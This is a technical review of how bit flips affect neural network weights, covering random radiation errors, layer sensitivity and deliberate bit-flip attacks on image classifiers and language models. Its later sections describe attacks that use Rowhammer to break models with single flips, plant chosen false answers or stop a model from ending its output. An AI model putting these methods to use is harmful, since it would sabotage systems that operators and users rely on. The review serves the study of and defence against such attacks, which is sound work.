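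For comparison, rounding the weights to integers adds noise of about 0.29 steps. Bit flips add that much only when the error rate reaches about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Even at 3 × 10⁻⁴ they add only about 2.6 steps, in a range of 256. This suggests that 8-bit networks should tolerate error rates that would ruin the accuracy of a large floating-point network, provided that no bits flip in their scale factors or biases.

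### Random flips in language models

Tests on language models support this, with a caveat. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of four models at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, running 1,000 trials on each model. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100, which is well above that of any intact model.

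| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials that failed | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

It's remarkable that a model can take 15 million wrong bits and usually keep working. But the last two models are about the same size and took about the same number of flips, and one failed 34 times while the other failed once. Size alone clearly doesn't settle how safe a quantized model is. (The difference between 0.1% and 0.2% is one trial against two, and means nothing.)

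The failures seem to come from particular flips rather than from the total number. In a smaller model, OPT-125M, 26 of 500 trials failed. Liu and Chen narrowed down the flipped bits in some of the worst trials, replayed the remaining candidates one at a time, and found single bits that could wreck the model on their own. The weights containing these bits multiplied an activation that reached about 6, while neighbouring activations mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero, so an ordinary weight error was magnified about 30 times more than usual.

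These figures are probably optimistic for a whole model in memory, because the experiment left out the scale factors, the normalization weights and the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word).

The bfloat16 models that Ko and colleagues tested failed at error rates several hundred thousand times lower. This is partly because flips also hit activations, but flips in exponent bits matter more. When Ko and colleagues flipped only top exponent bits in Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell to nearly the level of guessing in 10 of 100 trials at an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in 1 of 100 at an average of 0.15. Both results imply that about one such flip in 15 ruins the model.

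A damaged language model can fail in ways that a classifier can't. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, drifting meaning and sudden failures of generation as possible effects. Each word a language model generates becomes part of its input, so one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the answer. Huang and colleagues found that faults do more harm while the model is processing the prompt or generating the first word than later.

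### From error rates to time in orbit

Without error correction or scrubbing, the time a memory takes to reach a given bit error rate is that rate divided by the upset rate. The following times are for the example of ten million 8-bit weights.

| Bit error rate | Flipped bits | Time at the low-orbit estimate | Time at the JASON-2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 200 days | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 5.5 years | 2 days |
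| 10⁻⁵ | 800 | 55 years | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8,000 | 550 years | 7 months |

If the same ten million weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, the 1/N rule would put the danger point at 10⁻⁷, which the memory would reach in 200 days at the low-orbit estimate and in five hours at the JASON-2 rate. The 8-bit version should usually last to 10⁻⁵ or beyond, so in a fairly tough memory it would last longer than the satellite. A severe solar storm could still endanger it, because the worst five minutes in geostationary orbit would bring the most vulnerable memory to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

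A top exponent bit would flip much sooner in a language model. At the low-orbit estimate, a model with a billion bfloat16 weights would have one such flip every two days.

Scrubbing once a day would keep the bit error rate around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the low-orbit estimate, far below the level at which the image networks began to fail. But it wouldn't make dangerous flips rarer. In the floating-point version of the example, a top exponent bit would still flip about once in 200 days, but the damage would last a day at most.

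## Which layers and weights are most sensitive

A wrong weight does harm only if its error carries through the later layers and changes the final answer. Two flips that change a weight by the same amount can therefore have very different effects, depending on where in the network they occur.

### How an error travels to the output

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. If a flip changes one weight by δ and the matching input is x, that neuron's sum is wrong by δx. The layer's other neurons still give correct results.

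A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes one value at each position, and these values form a feature map. Every position uses the same weights, so a bit flip in one weight can cause errors across the whole map. The next convolution usually combines all the maps it receives, which spreads the error to every map it produces.

ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An error that moves a sum from −3 to −1 therefore disappears, because the output is zero either way, while one that moves a sum from 2 to 5 passes through in full.

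Older networks used S-shaped functions, which are flat at both ends. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out when such a function f hides an error. Suppose one neuron's output is wrong by ε, and a weight w connects it to a neuron whose correct sum is s. The second neuron's output is then wrong by

f(s + wε) − f(s)

An error in a weight barely changes a neuron's output if the weighted sums with and without the error lie on the same flat part of the activation function f. In Piuri's simulations, single errors still affected the results substantially.

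Normalization layers rescale the signals. Batch normalization, common in image networks, uses averages stored after training, so it multiplies an error by a fixed factor. Layer normalization, common in transformers, computes the mean and spread from the current signals. If one of 192 signals becomes enormous, layer normalization reduces it to about 13.8, but it also squeezes the other 191 to about −0.07 each, which erases the information they carried.

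A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the top two scores are 9 and 6, an error reverses their order only if it lowers the first relative to the second by more than 3. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which class is picked.

### Early layers in image networks

Yan and colleagues measured the sensitivity of each layer in three image classifiers. They flipped the sign bit, the top exponent bit and the top fraction bit of every parameter, one at a time, and tested the network after each flip. A layer's score is the largest loss of accuracy that any one of its flips caused. The results for ResNet56, in percentage points, were:

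| Bit flipped | First layer | Residual stack 1 | Residual stack 2 | Residual stack 3 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 28.1 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Top exponent bit | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The residual stacks are three groups of convolutional layers in the middle of the network. In the worst case, flipping the top exponent bit is equally harmful in every layer, so layers differ only under sign flips, which cause smaller errors.

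Yan and colleagues attribute these differences to ReLU. Without activation functions, the output would be a sum over all paths through the network, where each path multiplies the input by one weight from each layer. Flipping the sign of a weight would change the output by twice the contribution of the paths through that weight. If weights within a layer are similar in size, this change is about the same whichever layer the weight is in, so the differences between layers must come from the activations. An error from an early layer spreads to many neurons, so ReLU is unlikely to block all of it, while a later error affects fewer neurons and may be blocked completely.

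They also tested ResNets with 20, 56, 110 and 164 layers. The worst sign flip in the first layer did more harm in deeper networks, which fits this account.

The other two classifiers support the pattern less clearly. In VGG16, the worst sign flip in a weight lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in the first layer and by at most 0.1 points in the other layers listed. But in NIN, a network made only of convolutions, it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point in the first layer and 2.4 points in the last. NIN's worst sign flip was in a second-layer bias and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

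ReLU also can't explain why the last layers of ResNet56 and VGG16 are so robust, because no ReLU follows them. The number of classes may be a better explanation. A weight in the last layer affects only one class score. If a flip lowers that score, at worst the network misses every image of that class, which lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point with 100 classes, 0.1 with 1,000 and 10 with ten. The measured losses were 0.9 points for ResNet56 (100 classes), 0.0 for VGG16 (1,000) and 2.4 for NIN (ten). A flip that raises the score can do more damage, because the network then assigns images of other classes to that class, but a single sign flip rarely seems large enough for that.

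### Studies that find the last layers more vulnerable

Two studies cited by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning* found the opposite pattern. Kwon and colleagues (2016) added noise to the weights of LeNet-5, a small early image classifier, and found that the layers closer to the output were more vulnerable. Lopes and colleagues (2017) injected faults into a three-layer network on an FPGA and found that errors in the last layer had the largest effect.

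The FPGA result is weak evidence about stored weights because Lopes and colleagues flipped bits in the configuration memory, which defines the circuit. Each layer had its own circuit, and a fault in one can corrupt many of that layer's outputs at once. If the fault is in the last layer, no later layer can mask it.

Early layers also look fragile on average, which makes the LeNet-5 result harder to dismiss. A single unusual weight might explain that result, because Yan and colleagues recorded the worst case. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, instead measured the average loss of accuracy after flipping bits at a fixed low rate in one layer at a time. In every network they studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile and the large late layers were robust, even though a fixed rate flips more bits in a large layer.

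Depth seems to be a better explanation. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) flipped every weight bit, one at a time, in four small networks with fixed-point weights (integers with an implied scale). They compared the harm from each flip with several rankings of the bits. One ranking listed the bits at each position in the order of their weights in the network, from input to output. In an image classifier with five convolutional layers, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.80 with the harm (1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation), so weights nearer the input were usually more sensitive. In a network of two fully connected layers, the correlation for the top bit was −0.20, so later weights were slightly more sensitive. LeNet-5 is also shallow, so an early error has fewer layers in which to spread.

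The number format can hide or exaggerate differences between layers. In *Practical Trustworthiness Model for DNN in Dedicated 6G Application* (2023), flips of the top exponent bit made ResNet56 unreliable whichever layer they hit. In integer formats, if all layers share one scale factor, a flipped top bit causes the same absolute error everywhere, which is relatively larger in layers with small values. Giving each layer its own scale factor makes the error proportional to that layer's range of values.

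The evidence suggests that in deep image networks, the early layers are the most sensitive to errors of limited size. In shallow networks, the last layer can be at least as sensitive.

### Sensitivity per bit and share of the risk

Radiation hits bits at random, so a layer's share of the total risk depends on how many bits it has as well as how sensitive they are. Consider a made-up network with two layers of 8-bit weights:

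| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Bits | 16,000 | 32 million |
| Share of flips that do harm | 5% | 0.01% |
| Harmful bits | 800 | 3,200 |
| Share of the total risk | 20% | 80% |

A flip in the early layer is 500 times as likely to do harm as one in the late layer, but the late layer accounts for four fifths of the risk. The late layer's share can be even larger with 32-bit floating-point weights, because top exponent bits are dangerous in every layer and late layers can have far more of them. VGG16's last layer, for example, has about 2,400 times as many as its first.

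The same distinction applies when comparing whole networks. Three of the networks Weng and colleagues tested are versions of ECON-T, a chip that will compress data from a particle detector at CERN. Radiation there is about 1,000 times as intense as in space. They expect one flip per chip every 15 seconds, or 960 in the four hours between reloads of the weights.

| Version | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Number of sensitive bits |
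|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,240 | 100% | 10,240 |
| Medium | 12,720 | 63.5% | about 8,080 |
| Large | 61,344 | 6.5% | about 4,000 |

*Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a choice between a small network that needs full protection and a large one that needs protection for only a few of its bits. The large network also has fewer sensitive bits in total, so it should suffer fewer harmful flips even though it receives six times as many flips as the small one. However, a bit counts as sensitive here if flipping it raises the average error above its normal level by any amount.

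### Ranking individual weights and bits

Testing every bit is practical for a network with 2,000 weights but not for one with millions. Researchers therefore estimate sensitivity from the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by approximately

gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the gradient, or slope of the loss, with respect to that weight, and h is its curvature. Attackers use gradients too when they search for bits to flip.

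*HASHTAG* (2021) applies this kind of estimate to a change of sign, which makes δ equal to minus twice the weight. It scores each layer by the average of its five most sensitive weights. But training pushes the average slope towards zero, and when the slope is near zero, the curvature predicts the damage better. Neither term is reliable for a flipped top exponent bit, because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

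FKeras, the tool that Weng and colleagues built, uses curvature. The full set of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 4.5 million entries for the medium ECON-T network. FKeras avoids storing it by computing only the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply. If vᵢ are these directions, λᵢ the curvature along each and θ the list of all weights, the scores are

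Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · θ)vᵢ

This gives each weight one score. FKeras ranks the top bits of all weights by that score, then all the second bits, and so on.

The curvature score is most useful for comparing bits in the same position. Among the top bits of the large ECON-T network, its rank correlation with the measured harm was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the gradient and 0.35 for the order of the weights in the network. Across all bit positions, its correlation was 0.55, hardly better than the 0.53 from ranking top bits first in network order.

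All these rankings assume that a more significant bit does more harm. *MRFI* (2023) found this pattern in a fixed-point network, which consistently tolerated errors in lower bits better than in higher ones. But *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025) found many exceptions and attributed them to masking by later operations such as ReLU. In the medium ECON-T network, an earlier search method that relied on the assumption within each weight missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits.

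Suppose, for example, that the 8-bit weight of 0.05 from earlier has an input of 1 and the neuron's other products add up to zero, so the output is 0.05. Flipping the weight's top bit changes the sum before ReLU to −0.206, which ReLU turns into 0, an error of 0.05. Flipping the next bit instead changes the sum to 0.178, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the error is 0.128, more than twice as large even though the bit is less significant.

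PrioriFI, their newer tool, starts from the curvature ranking and revises it, using the results of earlier flips to choose the next one. On the large ECON-T network, it found half of the sensitive bits 37.5 times as fast as random testing, compared with 22.7 times for the curvature ranking alone. On a second detector network, it was 6.0 times as fast, compared with 4.2. On an image classifier, it was slightly slower than the curvature ranking, at 6.7 times the speed of random testing compared with 7.0.

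A bit flip's effect depends on the stored value as well as the bit's position. *TreeFI* (2026) tested floating-point activations in a small ResNet, using 65,536 single flips for each comparison. Flips of the same bit in the same layer had very different effects depending on the value. TreeFI therefore samples faults by value range as well as by layer and bit.

### Transformers and single influential weights

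Fewer results are available for transformers, but the top exponent bit appears to be the main danger there too. In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) made about 51,000 single flips in two vision transformers, which classify images by processing them as sequences of patches. About 3% of flips in the 32-bit weights caused a failure, and most of those failures were a total collapse. One bit in 32 is 3.1%, so this is about the failure rate one would expect if flipping the top exponent bit usually ruined the network and nearly all other flips were harmless.

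They also found that normalization layers were especially vulnerable. Each normalization parameter rescales or shifts one signal in every patch of the image, so an error in a single parameter affects the whole image.

However, radiation would hit normalization layers only about once in 580 flips, because they hold just 9,600 of the smaller transformer's 5.5 million parameters. Bhaduri and colleagues chose each flip by picking one of the network's parameter arrays at random, then a number within it. Normalization layers account for 50 of the 152 arrays, so about a third of flips chosen this way hit them. The 3% failure rate may therefore differ from the rate in orbit.

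Earlier studies that Bhaduri and colleagues summarize suggest that in vision transformers, the attention projections are the most sensitive weights in early layers and the feed-forward weights are the most sensitive in deeper layers. The attention projections help determine how image patches influence one another, while the feed-forward weights process each patch separately. Vision transformers also seem to lose accuracy faster than convolutional networks at the same bit error rate.

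Some language models depend heavily on a few individual weights. Yu and colleagues called these super weights and reported that setting them to zero badly damages a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model (1.20) exceed those in OLMo-1B (0.83).

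A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Both the effect and the single damaging bits that Liu and Chen found in OPT-125M seem to depend on unusually large activations. Ranking weights by size also misses some small attention projections that attackers target. For attacks on language models, Rahaman and colleagues instead score each layer by multiplying every weight by its gradient and adding up the absolute values of the products.

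Super weights contribute almost nothing to the risk from radiation. In a model with a billion bfloat16 weights, a given weight usually has three exponent bits whose flip would reduce it to nearly zero, out of 16 billion bits in total. At the flip rate estimated for low orbit, radiation would flip one of those three about once in two million years. Super weights are a greater risk in a deliberate attack, because the attacker can choose which bit to flip.

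## Bit-flip attacks: choosing the bits that do most damage

In simulations, flipping 13 well-chosen bits in the 8-bit weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy from 69.5% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) reported both results, and most later work on deliberate attacks builds on its method.

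### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs to know something about the network to choose which bits to flip. Most studies assume a "white-box" attacker, who has all the weights and can experiment on a private copy. This assumption can be realistic because many developers publish their models' weights. The attacker doesn't need the training data. Rakin and colleagues used a batch of 128 or 256 images, and didn't need the correct labels because their search compares the damaged network's outputs with those of the intact one. A "gray-box" attacker knows only the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers.

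To flip the bits, the attacker usually needs to run a program on the machine that holds the victim's weights, as a customer of a shared cloud server might. The usual method is Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness in DRAM that lets a program disturb memory it has no permission to write to. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and a given cell tends to flip in only one direction, so the attacker needs the chosen bit to be stored in a cell that flips the right way. Simulations avoid this problem by changing the weight in software.

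Radiation hits bits regardless of what they do, so its risk depends on the share of bits that are dangerous. An attacker needs only a few dangerous bits, however many harmless ones surround them. A large network with many spare weights can therefore be very robust to radiation but still easy to sabotage.

### Progressive bit search

ResNet-18 has 93.5 million weight bits and therefore about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of flips, so testing every combination is impractical. Rakin and colleagues introduced progressive bit search, which uses gradients to shortlist bits and then tests them.

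An 8-bit weight w with scale factor Δ and bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

w = Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀)

The gradient of the loss with respect to one bit is therefore the gradient with respect to the weight, times Δ, times the bit's place value. If the result is positive, a 1 in that position gives a higher loss than a 0, and if it is negative, the reverse is true.

The weight of 0.05 from earlier is stored as 25 (00011001) with a scale of 0.002. If the gradient with respect to the weight is −3, the gradient with respect to the top bit is −3 × 0.002 × (−128), or about 0.77. The bit is 0, so flipping it should raise the loss by about 0.77. The gradient with respect to the next bit is −3 × 0.002 × 64, or about −0.38. That bit is also 0, so flipping it would lower the loss, and an attacker should leave it alone.

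The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every bit and pick the bit with the largest gradient in each layer.
2. Flip the pick from one layer, measure the loss on the batch and restore the bit. Do the same for every other layer.
3. Make the flip that raised the loss most, and keep it.
4. Return to the first step with the damaged network, until its accuracy is down to chance.

The second step is necessary because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and flipping a top bit is a large one. The search also has to recompute the gradients after each flip, because the flip alters the signals in the network and so changes which bits matter next.

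Rakin and colleagues tested four 8-bit classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each flip count is the median of five runs with different batches of images.

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
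| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The larger ResNets were no harder to break than the smallest. In ResNet-50, the attack changed about one bit in 19 million.

The position of the layer affected the damage in much the same way as it does for random errors in deep image networks. When Rakin and colleagues confined the attack to the first layer of a VGG16 that sorts small images into ten classes, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. With 20 flips in the last layer, its accuracy was still 85%.

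### Why integer weights take several flips

An attacker can disable a floating-point network without searching for the most damaging bits. Rakin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight in a 32-bit ResNet-18, and the network stopped working. They concentrated on 8-bit networks because those were harder to attack.

The difference comes from the limited range of integers. In this scheme, the largest weight in a layer sets the scale factor and is stored as 127 or −127. A flipped weight must stay between −128 and 127, so it can barely exceed the layer's largest weight in size. The rest of the network can usually absorb much of one such error, so the attacker needs several flips, each chosen to add to the damage from the previous ones. By contrast, flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight can turn 0.05 into 10³⁷, which far outweighs every other signal.

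Using fewer bits per weight doesn't seem to protect against these attacks. Rakin and colleagues attacked four small ResNets with 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit weights. Most runs needed fewer than 20 flips, with no clear trend across formats. This makes sense because flipping the top bit changes a weight by half the range in all three.

The protection is also limited to the integer weights. An attacker who can flip bits in the biases and other high-precision parameters of a quantized network does not need to attack the 8-bit weights.

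### What a flip count measures

It is tempting to treat the number of flips as a measure of a network's robustness. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, give several reasons not to. They trained five copies each of two 8-bit classifiers from different random starting weights and attacked each copy five times. The task had ten classes, so chance was 10%. Averaging their results over the five copies gives:

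| Attacker's goal | Flips in ResNet-20 | Flips in VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 75% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy of 50% | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy of 25% | 8.5 | 15.4 |
| Accuracy of 11% | 19.0 | 73.0 |

VGG-11 looks almost four times as robust as ResNet-20 in the last row, but the two are nearly equal in the first. Most studies use a measure like the one in the last row, which exaggerates how much work an attacker has to do. VGG-11 is already useless at 25% accuracy, when it is wrong three times out of four, but it takes another 58 flips to bring it down to 11%.

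The usual threat model also allows unlimited flips, although every real method of causing them has a limit. Hector and colleagues recommend setting a fixed limit on the number of flips, or at least reporting results for several attack goals, as in the table.

The number of flips needed varies a lot between copies of the same network. To reach 11%, the five ResNet-20 copies needed between 7 and 27 flips on average, and the VGG-11 copies between 43 and 113. A defence that appears to double the number on a single trained copy may therefore have had no effect.

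One earlier study published a VGG-11 that an attacker could break with only ten bit flips. Hector and colleagues found that nearly all its weights were close to zero, but each layer had one with a magnitude of about 3. That weight sets the layer's scale factor, so flipping the top bit of any near-zero weight raises its magnitude to about 3 as well.

Training settings also affect the attack, at least for some architectures. In a network of four fully connected layers, a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) changed the count by about 45 flips. The chosen bits were all in the last layer at the lower rate and spread over the last three layers at the higher rate. In ResNet-20, by contrast, flips in the first convolutional layer and the first of three groups of layers did 73% of the damage.

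A high count may also just mean that the search was poor. Progressive bit search keeps the best flip at each step and doesn't go back to look for a better combination, so its count is only an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs. Hector and colleagues found that a very simple variation could do much better on fully connected networks.

### Flips in real graphics memory

Most, but not all, of these attacks exist only in simulation. Hector and colleagues cite an earlier study that used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on models stored in DRAM. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) later produced the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of hardware that runs most large networks. They found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

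They used four of the eight flips against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and ECC was off. Each weak cell has a fixed place in memory and always hit the same bit position within a weight. Two flips hit the top exponent bit and two hit fraction bits. For each flip, the researchers shifted the network in memory up to 50 times to hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

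Either of the two exponent flips was enough to make all five networks useless. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.3% to less than 0.1%, and the average over the five networks fell from 71.3% to about 0.1%. The fraction flips changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker needed far fewer than 50 attempts, because one of the exponent flips had removed over 99% of the networks' accuracy, on average, after eight attempts.

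GPUHammer didn't target particular weights. The damage came from the bit position alone, which confirms in hardware what Rakin and colleagues had simulated with a random exponent flip. The attack doesn't show that an attacker could flip the 13 particular bits needed to break an 8-bit ResNet-18, which would be much harder with only eight weak cells. The 32-bit versions of the networks weren't seriously damaged, because none of the flips landed on their top exponent bit. Two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no flips, although a stronger attack might find some.

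ECC would have corrected these single flips. On the A6000, ECC is optional and off by default because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed inference by 3 to 10% in the GPUHammer tests.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte of graphics memory on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer and 758 for another attack, GDDRHammer. The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times as many flips compares GPUHammer's result on the A6000 with GPUThor's on a weaker card, the A5000. With both attacks on the A6000, the factor is about 7,200. Some words of memory had two or three flips, which is more than the card's ECC can repair. With ECC on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour, and the researchers also used it to take control of the system.

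The other new attacks mostly target page tables, the records that determine which program may use which part of memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a co-author of GDDRHammer as saying that flips on the graphics card can give an attacker access to all the main processor's memory. An attacker with that access could presumably rewrite the weights directly, so the number of flips needed to break a network would hardly matter.

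### One flip in a language model

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reduced the language model Qwen-1.8B to a score of 0% on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, by flipping one bit. An earlier attack had flipped 500 sign bits in the same model, which still scored 94%. That result seemed to confirm researchers' initial expectation that language models would be more robust than ResNet-18 because they have thousands of times as many weights. But the score stayed high because the attack was weak, and Hector and colleagues had warned against mistaking a weak attack for a robust model.

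SBFA scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change one flip could make to it. It counts only flips that leave the weight within the normal range of its layer, which rules out the huge values that exponent flips can produce. This makes the change harder to notice and prevents numerical errors that would stop the program. The search then tries the 100 highest-scoring candidates on 100 questions and keeps the most harmful.

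The table shows the effect on MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Each bfloat16 result took one flip.

| Model | bfloat16, before and after | 8-bit weights, before and after | Flips in 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53%, 0% | 48%, 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71%, 0% | 63%, 0% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68%, 0% | 69%, 0% | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72%, 0% | 64%, 4% | 5 |
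| Qwen3-14B | 77%, 0% | 79%, 8% | 1 |

A score of 0% is worse than guessing, which would give 25%. Only exact matches with the right answer counted, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving valid answers, which a user would notice quickly.

Guo and colleagues ran two tests on each of seven models, flipping all the bits in software. One flip in the 8-bit weights was enough in 11 of the 14 cases, and in all 14 when the attacker could also flip bits in the parameters that quantization leaves in floating point.

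These results are compatible with the random flips described earlier if a small number of bits are critical. Random flips would rarely hit those bits, but an attacker could target them. Liu and Chen flipped about 15.7 million random bits in an 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B, and the model survived 96.6% of the time. At that error rate, any particular bit flips in 0.03% of trials. If each failure came from flipping a single critical bit, the 3.4% failure rate implies about 115 such bits among roughly 52 billion. This is a rough estimate, since combinations of flips may have caused some failures and the two studies defined failure differently.

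A single ordinary-sized error can do so much harm probably because an unusually large activation magnifies it, as with the worst random flips in OPT-125M.

### Attacking without the weights

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these large activations to find critical bits without gradients. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture as the victim, runs some public text through it, and finds the layer that changes the spread of the activations most. The attacker then scores each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the overall strength of its input, tries flipping the top bit of the highest-scoring weights in the public model, and attacks the same locations in the victim.

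In simulation, this broke four models with 4-bit weights:

| Model | Flips | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

Here the models' accuracy fell to about 25% rather than zero, because each question has four options and random guessing is right a quarter of the time. The flips also ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text, raising Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 14 to 665.

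Almalky and colleagues chose the bits using one set of school science questions, and the same flips damaged the models on every other test. This is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but weaker evidence supports the claim that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights either. The researchers argue that the critical locations stay the same when a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further for its own purposes), but they report results only for the public models.

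### Changing chosen answers

The attacks described so far are untargeted: they make the network worse at everything. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output, but it can still be crude. Almalky and colleagues tried to make models choose option C whatever the question was, and two bit flips in an 8-bit Llama-2-7B raised their success rate from 25% to 100%. A model that always answers C is as useless as one that guesses, and almost as easy to detect.

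The more worrying kind of targeted attack changes only a few answers, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth US president, as the first, and Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain.

Their search starts with a shortlist like SBFA's. It then looks for the flip that makes the false answers much more likely while doing little harm on unrelated material. The attack succeeded on all three models they tried. These are the results for the 8-bit versions, with scores on tests of reading comprehension (DROP), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA) after the attack:

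| Model | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% |

The models still worked, whereas SBFA's single flip left the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scoring 1%, 0% and 29% on the same tests. But Guo and colleagues give no scores for the intact models, so it isn't clear how much the targeted attack reduced their accuracy. Two questions are also a very small sample.

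Some false answers took more flips to plant than others. In the bfloat16 version of Qwen3-8B, one flip was enough to produce the answer William Henry Harrison, while "Sakiko", a name with no connection to the question, took eight. Planting an invented mountain as well brought the total to 32 flips and lowered the reading score to 52%. A false answer needs only a small change if the model already gives it some probability, while an absurd one needs larger changes that also affect other answers.

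Guo and colleagues also describe using Rowhammer to flip the bits on an old desktop computer, but they report no separate scores from it. Its 8 GB of memory is too little to hold even the smallest of the three models in 8-bit form alongside an operating system. The scores are therefore best read as simulation results.

### Making a model unable to stop

An attack can also make a model's answers longer and more expensive rather than wrong. Many recent language models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). The model ends its answer by producing a special stop token. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that some experts are much more active when the model is about to produce this token. If the router stops picking them, the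 model tends to keep writing, and customers who pay by the token would pay for the extra text.

The attack flips about three bits in the router for each expert it suppresses. In Mixtral-8x7B, suppressing 37 experts made answers about 26 times as long in a test that asks for the topic of news stories, while accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. In GPT-OSS-20B, answers became about three to seven times as long, depending on the test, and accuracy on the two classification tests fell by 1 and 6 points.

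The results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite show the method's limits. Suppressing six experts made its answers to the news test 385 times as long, but accuracy fell from 81% to 38%, and on SST-2 it fell from 92% to 2%. The increase in length is so large partly because the intact model's answers were only two or three tokens long, as the experiment's cap of 1,024 tokens per answer implies.

In principle, a provider could limit the cost with a similar cap on each answer, but the model would still run up to the cap. Lin, Zheng and their colleagues made all these flips in software and did not try them on a live system.

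## Triple modular redundancy: three copies and a majority vote

The most direct protection against a flipped bit is to store everything three times and use the value that at least two copies agree on. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy (TMR), and the circuit or code that compares the copies is called the voter. TMR protects stored weights extremely well against random flips if the copies fail independently and are repaired periodically.

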